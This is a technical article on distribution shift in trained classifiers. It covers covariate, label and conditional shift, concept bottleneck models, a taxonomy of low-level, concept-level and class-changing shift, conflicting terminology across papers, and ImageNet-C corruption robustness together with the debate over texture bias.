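# Distribution shifts at deployment: low-level corruption, concept-level change, and how each breaks a trained model

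## What a deployed classifier is and how its data can change

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives after deployment. It can happen when a hospital replaces its scanners, when spammers change their wording, or when a vision system trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. Researchers call the distribution of the training data the source distribution and that of the deployment data the target distribution. How much harm a shift does depends on what changed and which part of the model the change affects, so this section describes the model first and then the data.

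### From photograph to class

A classifier is a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might name the species of a bird in a photograph. The photograph enters as a grid of pixel values, x. The first part of the model, the encoder, turns that grid into a vector of features, a long list of numbers that summarise the image but mostly don't correspond to anything a person could name. The last part, the label predictor, turns the features into one score per species, and the model outputs the species with the highest score. The encoder is often a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and the label predictor is a small layer on top of it for the task at hand.

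Some models, called concept bottleneck models, have a human-readable stage between the features and the label. They first convert the features into concept scores, numbers for how strongly a human-readable attribute is present, and the label predictor receives only those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their best bottleneck model got 19.9% of the test birds wrong, against 17.5% for a standard model. The researchers set the attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. Later designs do not need hand-made attribute labels. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes the label-free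 variant, which uses the language model GPT-3 to generate the concepts and then trains a layer to align image features with them.

In the notation of Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, the whole path fits on one line:

x → φ(x) → v = Cφ(x) → Wv + b

Here φ is the encoder. Each row of the matrix C is a direction in feature space that represents one concept, such as "stripes" or "fin". The concept score is the inner product of the feature vector with that direction, so it is large when the features point that way. W holds the weight of each concept for each class, and b adds a constant per class. The stage is a bottleneck because there are far fewer concepts than features.

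No later stage has access to the original image, so an early error affects every stage after it. The stages can also fail separately. The concept scores may be wrong while the weights in W are good, or the scores may be right but the weights unsuited to the new setting. Koh's team used this separation to let a person correct a wrong concept value and thereby update the final prediction. Accuracy improved substantially when they simulated such corrections. An ordinary classifier also has an encoder and a label predictor, but no interpretable values between them, so faults are harder to locate.

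Training sets the numbers in these matrices, which are the model's weights. It uses a loss function ℓ to measure how bad each prediction f(xᵢ) is on labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this average stands in for the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute. The average is a fair substitute only if the examples come from the population on which the model will be used.

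Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a narrower task. It can update the whole network or, as is common with foundation models, only a small layer at the end. A normalisation layer sits between other layers and rescales the features passing through it, typically by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In batch normalisation, a widely used version, a deployed model normally uses the means and standard deviations recorded during training, so it retains summary statistics of the source distribution.

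### One distribution, two ways to split it

Write y for the correct class of an input. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of meeting the input x together with the label y, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first product multiplies p(x), how often each kind of input occurs, by p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. The second multiplies p(y), how often each class occurs, by p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class. Both products always equal the joint distribution, so if it differs between source and target, at least one factor in each product must differ too. Each standard kind of shift is defined by assuming that only one factor in a product changes.

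Covariate shift occurs when p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Suppose a model predicts from people's smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how heavily, but a person whose smoking habits stay the same has the same risk as before. In computer vision, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night.

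In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it, so the same X-ray now indicates a higher chance of disease. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 4% of those without. If 0.1% of patients are ill, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 2% chance of having pneumonia. If 5% are ill, the chance is 51%. A model that still assumes the August frequencies will therefore tend to flag too few cases, which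 is why Lipton and his colleagues suspect that the true January rate in their example is above 5%.

In conditional shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. The textbook chapter's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more consequential case from medicine. When clinicians moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3, the definition changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, which changed which patients count as having sepsis. Much of the literature calls this kind of shift "concept shift" or "concept drift", and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats all three names as synonyms. "Conditional shift" is the safest term when concept scores are also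 being discussed, because the "concept" in "concept drift" is the class the model has to learn, not an attribute such as wing colour.

### Why an unchanged p(y|x) is not enough

Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the right answer for every input stays the same. A model with the correct p(y|x) would not get worse, as Storkey points out. But real models only approximate p(y|x), and they approximate it best where they had the most data. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) warns against assuming that covariate shift is harmless, since with finite data, training may produce a simple function that fits well where source inputs are dense and badly where target inputs are. Similarly, a straight line can fit one stretch of a curve very well and be useless a little further along.

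One common remedy is to weight the training examples, so that those typical of the target count for more:

E_target[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_source[ (p_target(x) / p_source(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The weight contains only p(x) because p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target, so it cancels. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it has positive probability, and the formula works only if the source's support covers the target's. For a target input outside the source's support, p_source(x) is zero, so the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The textbook chapter mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set had none.

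The same chapter gives a starker example, in which a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so this is by definition covariate shift, which is supposedly mild. But the training data contains no cartoons, and reweighting the photographs cannot add any. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift works only if every class in the target data also occurs in the source data.

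### Cause and effect

The pneumonia example shows that the definitions can overlap. It is label shift because the class frequencies changed, but p(y|x) also changed, from 2% to 51%, so on a loose reading it is conditional shift too. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to clear up this kind of confusion in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found that researchers used several names for the same concept and sometimes used the same name for different concepts. Some published definitions of covariate shift required p(y|x) to stay fixed, and one required it to change.

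Moreno-Torres and colleagues solve this by tying each definition to the direction of causation, a distinction they credit to Fawcett and Flach. In card-fraud detection, they say, the inputs determine the label, because the user's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent or not. In diagnosis the label determines the inputs, because diseases cause symptoms. They allow covariate shift only where x causes y, and label shift (which they call "prior probability shift") only where y causes x. Conditional shift then means that the link from cause to effect changes while the distribution of the cause stays fixed. In the fraud case, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. In the diagnosis case, p(x|y) changes and p(y) does not. Under these definitions, the winter rise in pneumonia is only label shift. The disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, and p(y|x) changes as a result.

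The rule has a causal justification. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Writing more sevens, for example, doesn't change how people draw them. But a classifier that predicts the intended digit from the image works from effect to cause, and its p(y|x) can change when only the digit frequencies do, because it depends on both those frequencies and how people draw each digit. Storkey concludes that a model of p(y|x) may do very well while nothing changes and still be the wrong model to rely on when something does. The exception is a task in which every input has exactly one possible label. Then p(y|x) is always 0 or 1, new class frequencies cannot change it, and a change in those frequencies satisfies the formulas for both covariate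 and label shift.

Finding the causal direction requires knowing something about where the labels came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose asking whether the label would have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If the images are photographs of skin lesions and the labels are biopsy results, the edit would not change the label, so the disease causes the image. If the label is instead a doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the same photographs, the edit would change it, so the image causes the label. They admit that some cases are hard to settle with this test, such as an expert whose visual verdicts nearly always match the biopsy.

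Moreno-Torres's group set aside shifts in which both factors change at once, partly because they thought them rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve. The first reason now looks weak, since Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. This is plausible because a new hospital can bring older patients, different diseases and different machines at once. The second reason still has merit, because without an assumption about what stays fixed, nothing can be carried over from source to target. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), for example, takes an intermediate approach and studies a covariate shift and a label shift that happen one after the other. The pure types are probably better treated as assumptions that make a problem solvable than as descriptions of the shifts a deployed model usually encounters.

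### What the probabilities leave out

The scheme stops being informative for changes of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners and in patient populations as sources of covariate shift. Butler and colleagues instead classify new imaging equipment as a change in p(x|y). Castro's team separate scanner changes from population changes by adding a variable for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new population changes the anatomy, while a new scanner changes how it is measured. Storkey's earlier category of "domain shift" covers the scanner case, and his example is two cameras that render the same scene at different brightness.

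The right fix depends on which kind of change occurred. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the distribution of the inputs is visibly different. The team tries reweighting, but it barely helps. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the equipment.

The same problem arises with the bird classifier. Slightly blurring a photograph of a gull changes p(x), and so does photographing the gull on grass instead of water. The bird is still a gull in both cases, so both changes are correctly called "covariate shift". But the blur leaves the scene unchanged and may still distort the features the encoder produces, while the grass changes the scene itself, which the encoder may represent accurately and the label predictor then misuse. Choi and colleagues instead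 sort shifts by their effect on concepts and classes, because neither p(x) nor p(y|x) refers to what an input means or to the parts of a model.

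## Definitions of low-level, concept-level and class-changing shift

A low-level shift changes the signal but not the scene. For example, a photograph of a gull on water may be noisier, blurrier or more coarsely pixelated than those in the training set. A concept-level shift changes which attributes or settings appear, or how they are combined, while the classes keep their meaning, as when gulls appear on grass instead of water. A class-changing shift changes the classes themselves. A species missing from the training data may appear, or ornithologists may decide that two species are one, so that photographs that used to need different labels now need the same label.

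These descriptions are enough for everyday use, but they rely on words like "scene" and "meaning", and predicting how a model will fail requires more exact definitions. Choi and colleagues defined low-level and concept-level shift formally. Their definitions don't work if taken literally, but they are close to what is needed.

### Transformations, scores and predictions

Choi and colleagues start from a finite list of input transformations, t₀, t₁, …, tₖ. Each one turns an image into another image, for example by adding noise or replacing the background, except t₀, which does nothing. In the source, every input goes through t₀. In the target, at least one of the others has a positive probability. If μ(tᵢ) is the probability that the target applies tᵢ, the target distribution is a mixture:

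p_target(x, y) = Σᵢ μ(tᵢ) · p(tᵢ⁻¹(x), y)

Here tᵢ⁻¹(x) is the original image (or images) that tᵢ turns into x. The formula doesn't change the label y, so a gull with a new background is still labelled "gull". The class frequencies can't change either, because summing both sides over all images gives p_target(y) = p(y). The set-up therefore excludes label shift and class-changing shift.

The definitions compare two distributions. To get the distribution of concept scores, P_con, take all the inputs, run them through the encoder and the concept scorer, and record how often each combination of scores comes up. To get the distribution of predictions, P_pred, pass those scores on through the label predictor and record how often each output comes up. Then:

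- Low-level shift: P_con is the same in source and target.
- Concept-level shift: P_con differs between source and target, but P_pred is the same.

Under a low-level shift, P_pred also stays the same, because the label predictor is unchanged and gives the same outputs for the same scores. Choi and colleagues give Gaussian noise, blurring and pixelation as examples of low-level shift, and a land background in place of a water background as an example of concept-level shift.

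In a model that works perfectly, noise does not affect the concept scores. A change of background correctly changes the background score, but the label predictor gives that score no weight, so the predicted bird stays the same.

### What happens with a fragile model

In a real model, noise can change the concept scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that noise lowers the "water background" score from 0.9 to 0.6 across a set of photographs. The photographs still show water, but P_con has changed, so by the definition this is not a low-level shift. It is a concept-level shift if the model predicts the species in the same proportions as before, and otherwise it belongs to neither category. A more robust model might give the noisy photographs the same scores as the clean ones, and for that model the noise would be a low-level shift. The category therefore depends on the model, which is awkward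 for a scheme meant to help predict how models fail.

Choi and colleagues list two failure modes that conflict with their own definitions. In the first, the concept scorer is not robust to low-level shift, which they note violates their requirement for a low-level shift. In the second, the label predictor's outputs change distribution under concept-level shift, which violates their requirement for a concept-level shift. Read literally, these requirements mean that neither kind of shift could change the distribution of predictions, because any shift that did so would no longer qualify.

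The later conference version, *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same definitions and failure modes but leaves out the formal account of the transformations. This omission matters because requiring P_pred to stay the same makes sense only if the class frequencies stay the same, which the transformations guaranteed. If gulls become more common, for example, a perfect classifier should predict "gull" more often, which changes P_pred. Even when class frequencies are fixed, an unchanged P_pred is weak evidence that the model still works, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, leaving P_pred the same while accuracy falls.

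We separate what an image shows from what the model computes about it. Let a be the list of attributes that a careful person would record from the image. A low-level shift is a change that leaves a and the class unchanged, whatever its effect on the model. Noise that lowers the model's "water background" score from 0.9 to 0.6 is still a low-level shift, which the model has handled badly.

Some researchers already rely on a human judge of this sort. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* studies the effect of having a human expert correct a model's wrongly predicted concepts on out-of-distribution inputs, which assumes that those concepts have correct values. A dataset's attribute labels can't always replace the human judge, because majority-vote labels like those of Koh's team don't reflect how the individual bird looks.

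With heavy enough pixelation, even a person can't tell whether a bird's beak is hooked. The beak itself hasn't changed, but if two species differ only in their beaks, no model could tell them apart from the image without outside information. It seems best to call a corruption low-level only while a person could still record features like this from the image, though this leaves a fuzzy boundary.

### Complete concept sets and the constant classifier

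The third failure mode Choi and colleagues list is a missing concept. If a bird classifier scores "water background" and "grass" but not bill shape, adjusting the weights cannot make it reliable. They call a concept set complete if there is a label predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in the source and the target, under both low-level and concept-level shifts.

Every concept set passes this test, so no set is incomplete under this definition. If every weight in W is zero and b is largest for "gull", the label predictor Wv + b predicts "gull" for every photograph in both the source and the target, and its predictions have the same distribution in both. This is true even if the set contains only one concept and that concept is useless.

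They evidently meant something stronger, since they say that completeness implies a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both domains. An accuracy condition supplies what is missing. Say that a concept set is complete, up to a small error rate ε, if a single label predictor satisfies both of these:

P_source(predicted class ≠ y) ≤ ε and P_target(predicted class ≠ y) ≤ ε

The constant classifier now fails unless nearly every bird is a gull. A bad concept set can also fail the condition. Suppose the task has two classes, waterbirds and land birds, and the only concept in the set is "water background". If 45% of the source photographs show waterbirds on water, 45% show land birds on land, and the other two combinations make up 5% each, predicting the class from the background is right 90% of the time. In a target where all four combinations are equally common, half the birds on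 each background are waterbirds, so any rule based on the background alone is right exactly 50% of the time. The set is therefore incomplete for any ε below one half.

A label predictor can also miss the target because noise has ruined the scores, even when the concept set is complete. To test the concepts themselves, the condition should use the human record a instead of the model's scores.

With that record in hand, all three categories can refer to the same formula. The rules of probability always allow this split:

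p(x, a, y) = p(y) · p(a|y) · p(x|a, y)

A pure low-level shift changes only p(x|a, y). The same scenes occur in the same proportions, but the camera renders them differently. Label shift changes only p(y). A concept-level shift changes p(a|y). For example, gulls may be on grass more often than before, while the rule for what counts as a gull stays the same. A class-changing shift occurs when that rule changes, or when some inputs belong to a class absent from the training labels.

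The proviso about the labelling rule is necessary because a new definition also changes p(a|y). The move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 altered the mix of signs among patients labelled as having sepsis, although the patients themselves had not changed. A change in the patients under a fixed definition would produce much the same probabilities, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how people assign the labels.

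### Meaning depends on the task

The same change in the data can be a different type of shift depending on the model's task. A delivery of green bananas is a concept-level shift for a model that names fruit, because green bananas are still bananas and colour is mostly irrelevant to the label. For a model that judges ripeness, colour nearly determines the answer, so the delivery mainly brings more fruit of the class "unripe", which is closer to label shift.

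*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, to show that the same shift can harm a model on one task but not on another. Suppose the training images are mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, and the test images contain every combination of colour and shape equally often. A model may learn colour more easily than shape. A model trained to predict colour will then do well on the test images, but one trained to predict shape will do badly because it relied on colour, which no longer indicates the shape.

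Noise and blur are not low-level shifts for every task. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, point out that a change in image statistics can indicate that an imaging system has failed. For a program that monitors cameras for faults, blur separates the faulty class from the working one. Similarly, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, count AI-generated images of familiar classes as covariate shift relative to ordinary photographs, which is right if the task is to name the object. But a detector of generated images can rely only on the small statistical differences that someone naming the object would ignore.

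Lighting can also make a low-level shift look like a change in the object. Under a yellowish lamp, an unripe banana looks ripe. The fruit is the same and only the signal has changed, but a person who doesn't know about the lamp would record the wrong colour. So the careful person in the definition needs to know something about how the image was produced, as well as what the labels are for. Whether a transformation is low-level or concept-level therefore has to be decided separately for each task.

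### The clash of names

Much of the literature uses other names for these shifts, and often one name for several of them. "Semantic shift" is the most ambiguous. In out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, it means the arrival of new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it in those words, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives a formula in which the training and test labels have no class in common. The formula describes an extreme form of class-changing shift, since a deployed model usually receives inputs from the old classes as well as the new ones.

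Other papers describe the same situation, but their formulas define something different. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), defines semantic shift, which it also calls concept shift, as a change in p(y|x), and gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that encounters a fox. But if nothing in the source could have looked like that fox, p(x) was zero there, so p(y|x) was undefined and could not change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), at first requires p(y|x) to change while p(x) stays the same. Its motivating case is a self-driving car's vision system that knows cars and meets a bicycle, but streets with bicycles surely have a different p(x). Gabetni and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in p(y) and explain that they mean unseen classes. A new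 class does change p(y), but p(y) also changes when pneumonia becomes more common in winter, even though no new class appears.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the term for changes in class frequency, including an added class, and for redefined labels. Viviers and colleagues give a formal definition that matches none of the others. They split each image into a smooth, low-frequency part and fine detail. A semantic shift changes the distribution of the smooth part, while a covariate shift changes the fine detail that goes with a given smooth part. Dimming every photograph changes the smooth part, so it would be a semantic shift, although they elsewhere give lighting as an example of covariate shift. Two bird species that differ only in fine streaks on the breast would differ in the "covariate" part. They also write of "high-level image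 statistics" and "low-level semantics", so readers who use "low-level" for noise and blur will take the terms the wrong way round.

"Label shift" is safer, but not every author uses it to mean a change in class frequencies. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) use it in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* for a change in how features map to labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* associates it with reweighted classes, later editing and mislabelling.

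Conditional shift is usually called "concept drift" or "concept shift", but it is different from concept-level shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* illustrates concept shift with two classes that merge into one, like the two bird species at the start of this section.

| Name | What changes | Where it has this sense | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, population drift | p(x), with p(y\|x) fixed | Standard; *Factorizable joint shift revisited* gives both names | Low-level or concept-level |
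| Semantic shift | New classes arrive | *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, *ImageNet-OOD* | Class-changing |
| Semantic shift | p(y\|x) | Tamang and colleagues; Wang and colleagues in their opening definition | Redefined labels by the formula, new classes by the examples |
| Semantic shift | p(y) | Gabetni and colleagues | Label shift by the formula, new classes by intention |
| Semantic shift | Class frequencies, the list of classes, or a label's definition | *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* | Label shift or class-changing |
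| Semantic shift | The smooth part of the image | Viviers and colleagues | No match |
| Concept shift, concept drift, conditional shift | p(y\|x) | *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | Usually class-changing, through a redefined label |
| Label shift, prior probability shift, target shift | p(y), with p(x\|y) fixed | Standard; *Factorizable joint shift revisited* gives all three names | Outside the three categories |
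| Label shift | The mapping from features to labels | Lee and colleagues | Class-changing, through a redefined label |

When a paper's formula and its examples disagree, the examples are normally the better guide to what its experiments tested.

### Other ways of sorting the same shifts

Researchers also disagree about which category a given shift belongs to. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds from another collection, and in its training set the type of bird is correlated with the background. Choi and colleagues classify it as concept-level shift, Lee and colleagues as output-level shift, and Wang and colleagues as covariate shift. Each group has a reason for its choice, because each sorts shifts by a different feature.

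Lee and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the network they expect to need changing. Their input-level shifts are image corruptions, which correspond directly to low-level shift. In their feature-level shifts, the source and target have the same classes but different subgroups within them. For example, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables in each. This is concept-level shift, at least when the label is as broad as "vegetables".

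The mapping does not hold at the output level, where Lee and colleagues group two different kinds of shift. In one, an artificial task, they renumber the ten classes of a standard image dataset, so that class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. Every label has a new meaning, so this is a class-changing shift. But the output level also includes Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender. In both, the target set has equal numbers of each combination of label and correlated attribute, and the labels keep their meanings.

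Lee and colleagues explain that in an output-level shift the features stay the same while the mapping from features to labels changes. This describes the renumbered classes, where the correct labels themselves change. In Waterbirds, a waterbird is still a waterbird, but the trained model's mapping has to change because it had come to rely on the background. Sorting shifts by the repair they need is reasonable, but it assumes an answer to how far the kind of shift should decide the method of adaptation.

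Lee and colleagues have to judge the level of shift in their two datasets of natural shifts, because neither is labeled with one. They place Camelyon17, which contains medical images from different hospitals, near the input level because the lighting differs between hospitals. They place a collection of satellite images from different regions near the feature level because the shape and spacing of the buildings stand out in such images.

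Wiles and colleagues sort by attributes instead. They describe each image by a list of attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, one of which is the label, and split the joint distribution like this:

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

They assume that only the distribution of the attributes changes, while the process that turns attributes into an image stays fixed. In the test distribution, every combination of attributes is equally likely, which is convenient for measurement but unlikely in deployment. They distinguish three kinds of shift. In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training but not in testing, like colour and shape in the dSprites example. In low-data drift, some value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in testing, as when only a handful of the training shapes are red. In unseen data shift, a value is missing from training.

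Spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift are all concept-level shifts when applied to any attribute other than the label, and they divide that category more finely than Choi and colleagues do. Wiles and colleagues argue that with one label and one other attribute, every possible shift can be built from these three kinds. Their reason is that p(label) is the sum, over the values of the other attribute, of p(label | attribute) · p(attribute). Spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change p(attribute).

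Low-level shift fits less well. Blur violates the assumption because it changes how a given scene turns into an image. A researcher could avoid this by adding "sharpness" to the list of attributes, much as Wiles and colleagues treat the hospital as an attribute because hospitals may stain their cell samples differently. But then blur and a new background become the same kind of shift, and the distinction between signal and scene disappears. Wiles and colleagues also require the training data in an unseen data shift to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn to ignore it. Blur would fail this requirement if all the training photographs were sharp.

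Class-changing shift fits the scheme even less well. Formally, a new class could be an unseen value of the label attribute, but it makes no sense for a model to learn to ignore the attribute it has to predict. Redefined labels directly contradict the assumption, because once class 0 becomes class 9, different images go with "9". The scheme's closest equivalent is a separate function for label noise, which Wiles and colleagues include to represent annotators who disagree or make mistakes.

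Wang and colleagues divide the attributes into semantic attributes (Y_S), which determine the category, and covariate attributes (Y_C), which can vary freely without changing it. A semantic shift is a change in p(Y_S), and a covariate shift is a change in p(Y_C). The two are independent axes, so a shift can lie along either or both. In their self-driving example, a bicycle is a semantic shift, nightfall is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Testing a model trained on the image collection ImageNet with pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, also involves both shifts, because the categories and the general look of the images change together.

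This independence is the scheme's main strength, and the three categories should be independent too. A foggy photograph of an unknown species on unfamiliar ground involves a low-level, a concept-level and a class-changing shift at once. Wang and colleagues also have a good reason to separate changes in Y_S from changes in Y_C. Training teaches a classifier to respond to Y_S and ignore Y_C, so the two kinds of change should affect it differently.

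New classes fall on the semantic axis, but so does an ordinary change in class frequencies, because more gulls means more gull attributes. The covariate axis covers both low-level and concept-level shift. Wang and colleagues test it with corrupted photographs, artistic renditions of familiar objects and Waterbirds, and the scheme does not distinguish noise from new backgrounds. A redefined label falls on neither axis, because the function from Y_S to the category can change while the images and all their attributes stay the same.

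The definition also misses some changes in how often attributes occur together. In the earlier example with invented figures, 90% of the source photographs showed a bird on its usual background, while all four combinations were equally common in the target. Waterbirds and water backgrounds each make up half of the photographs in both source and target, so p(Y_S) and p(Y_C) are unchanged. Nothing has shifted by Wang and colleagues' definition, yet a classifier that relies on the background drops from 90% accuracy to 50%. The definition would have to compare the joint distribution p(Y_S, Y_C), instead of the two separately, to detect the change.

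## How image corruptions that leave the meaning intact break a model

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies 76.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When Burns and Steinhardt (2021) also tested it on the same photographs with noise, blur, frost and similar damage added, its accuracy averaged 38.1% (*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*). The damage did not change the right answers, and people cope well with most damage of this kind.

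These are low-level shifts, so the trouble has to start in the encoder.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Researchers may train on any other images, but the benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to measure how a model handles unfamiliar damage. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. The accuracy of Burns and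 Steinhardt's CIFAR-10 model fell from 94.8% to 72.3% on the corrupted images.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But it also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error from each term to isolate the harm done by corruption, ResNets did no better than AlexNet and possibly a little worse, so years of progress on clean photographs had not reduced that harm.

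Hendrycks and Dietterich cite two 2017 studies that compared networks with human vision. In one, by Dodge and Karam, people did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on that type of damage. In the other, Robert Geirhos and others found that training on one distortion did not carry over to others, and that people and networks made different mistakes.

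*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications. The benchmark treats every corrupted image as the model's first encounter with that corruption. A camera with frost on its lens produces thousands of frosted images in a row, and a deployed system could use the early ones to adjust to the rest. An ImageNet-C score is therefore best read as a measure of performance before any adjustment.

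### Texture and fine detail

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would use it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) mentions an extreme case in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label of each handwritten digit. Models trained on those images performed poorly on images without that pixel. In ordinary photographs, a model can rely on the texture of an animal's coat in a similar way.

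In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image model. One of the networks, ResNet-50, classified the cat as an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1% of the time.

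Texture and other small details are enough to classify much of ImageNet. One network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of anything, yet its top five guesses included the right class for 70.0% of the photographs. The team then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the shapes but makes the textures useless. When the same kind of network was trained and tested on these images, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%.

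Training ResNet-50 on both the repainted and the original images cut its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, although neither set contained the test corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model relying more on shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort a texture but leave the object's outline fairly stable.

Training on repainted images makes a network more robust to corruption, but probably not because it strengthens the network's preference for shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a network first on edge maps (line drawings extracted from photographs) and then on edge maps and photographs together. On 400 images with conflicting cues, it chose the shape 155 times, compared with 144 for a network trained on repainted images and 63 for one trained only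 on photographs. If a preference for shape made networks robust, the edge-map network should have been at least as robust as the others. But training on edge maps did not consistently help against corruption, while training on repainted images did. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made the difference and that the stronger preference for shape was a by-product.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture in the conflict images covered the background as well as the object, and brought pieces of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away texture while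 keeping the main edges, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall shape, and a fine grid also breaks up the parts. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with their captions.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3×3 grid | Shuffled 6×6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
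| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

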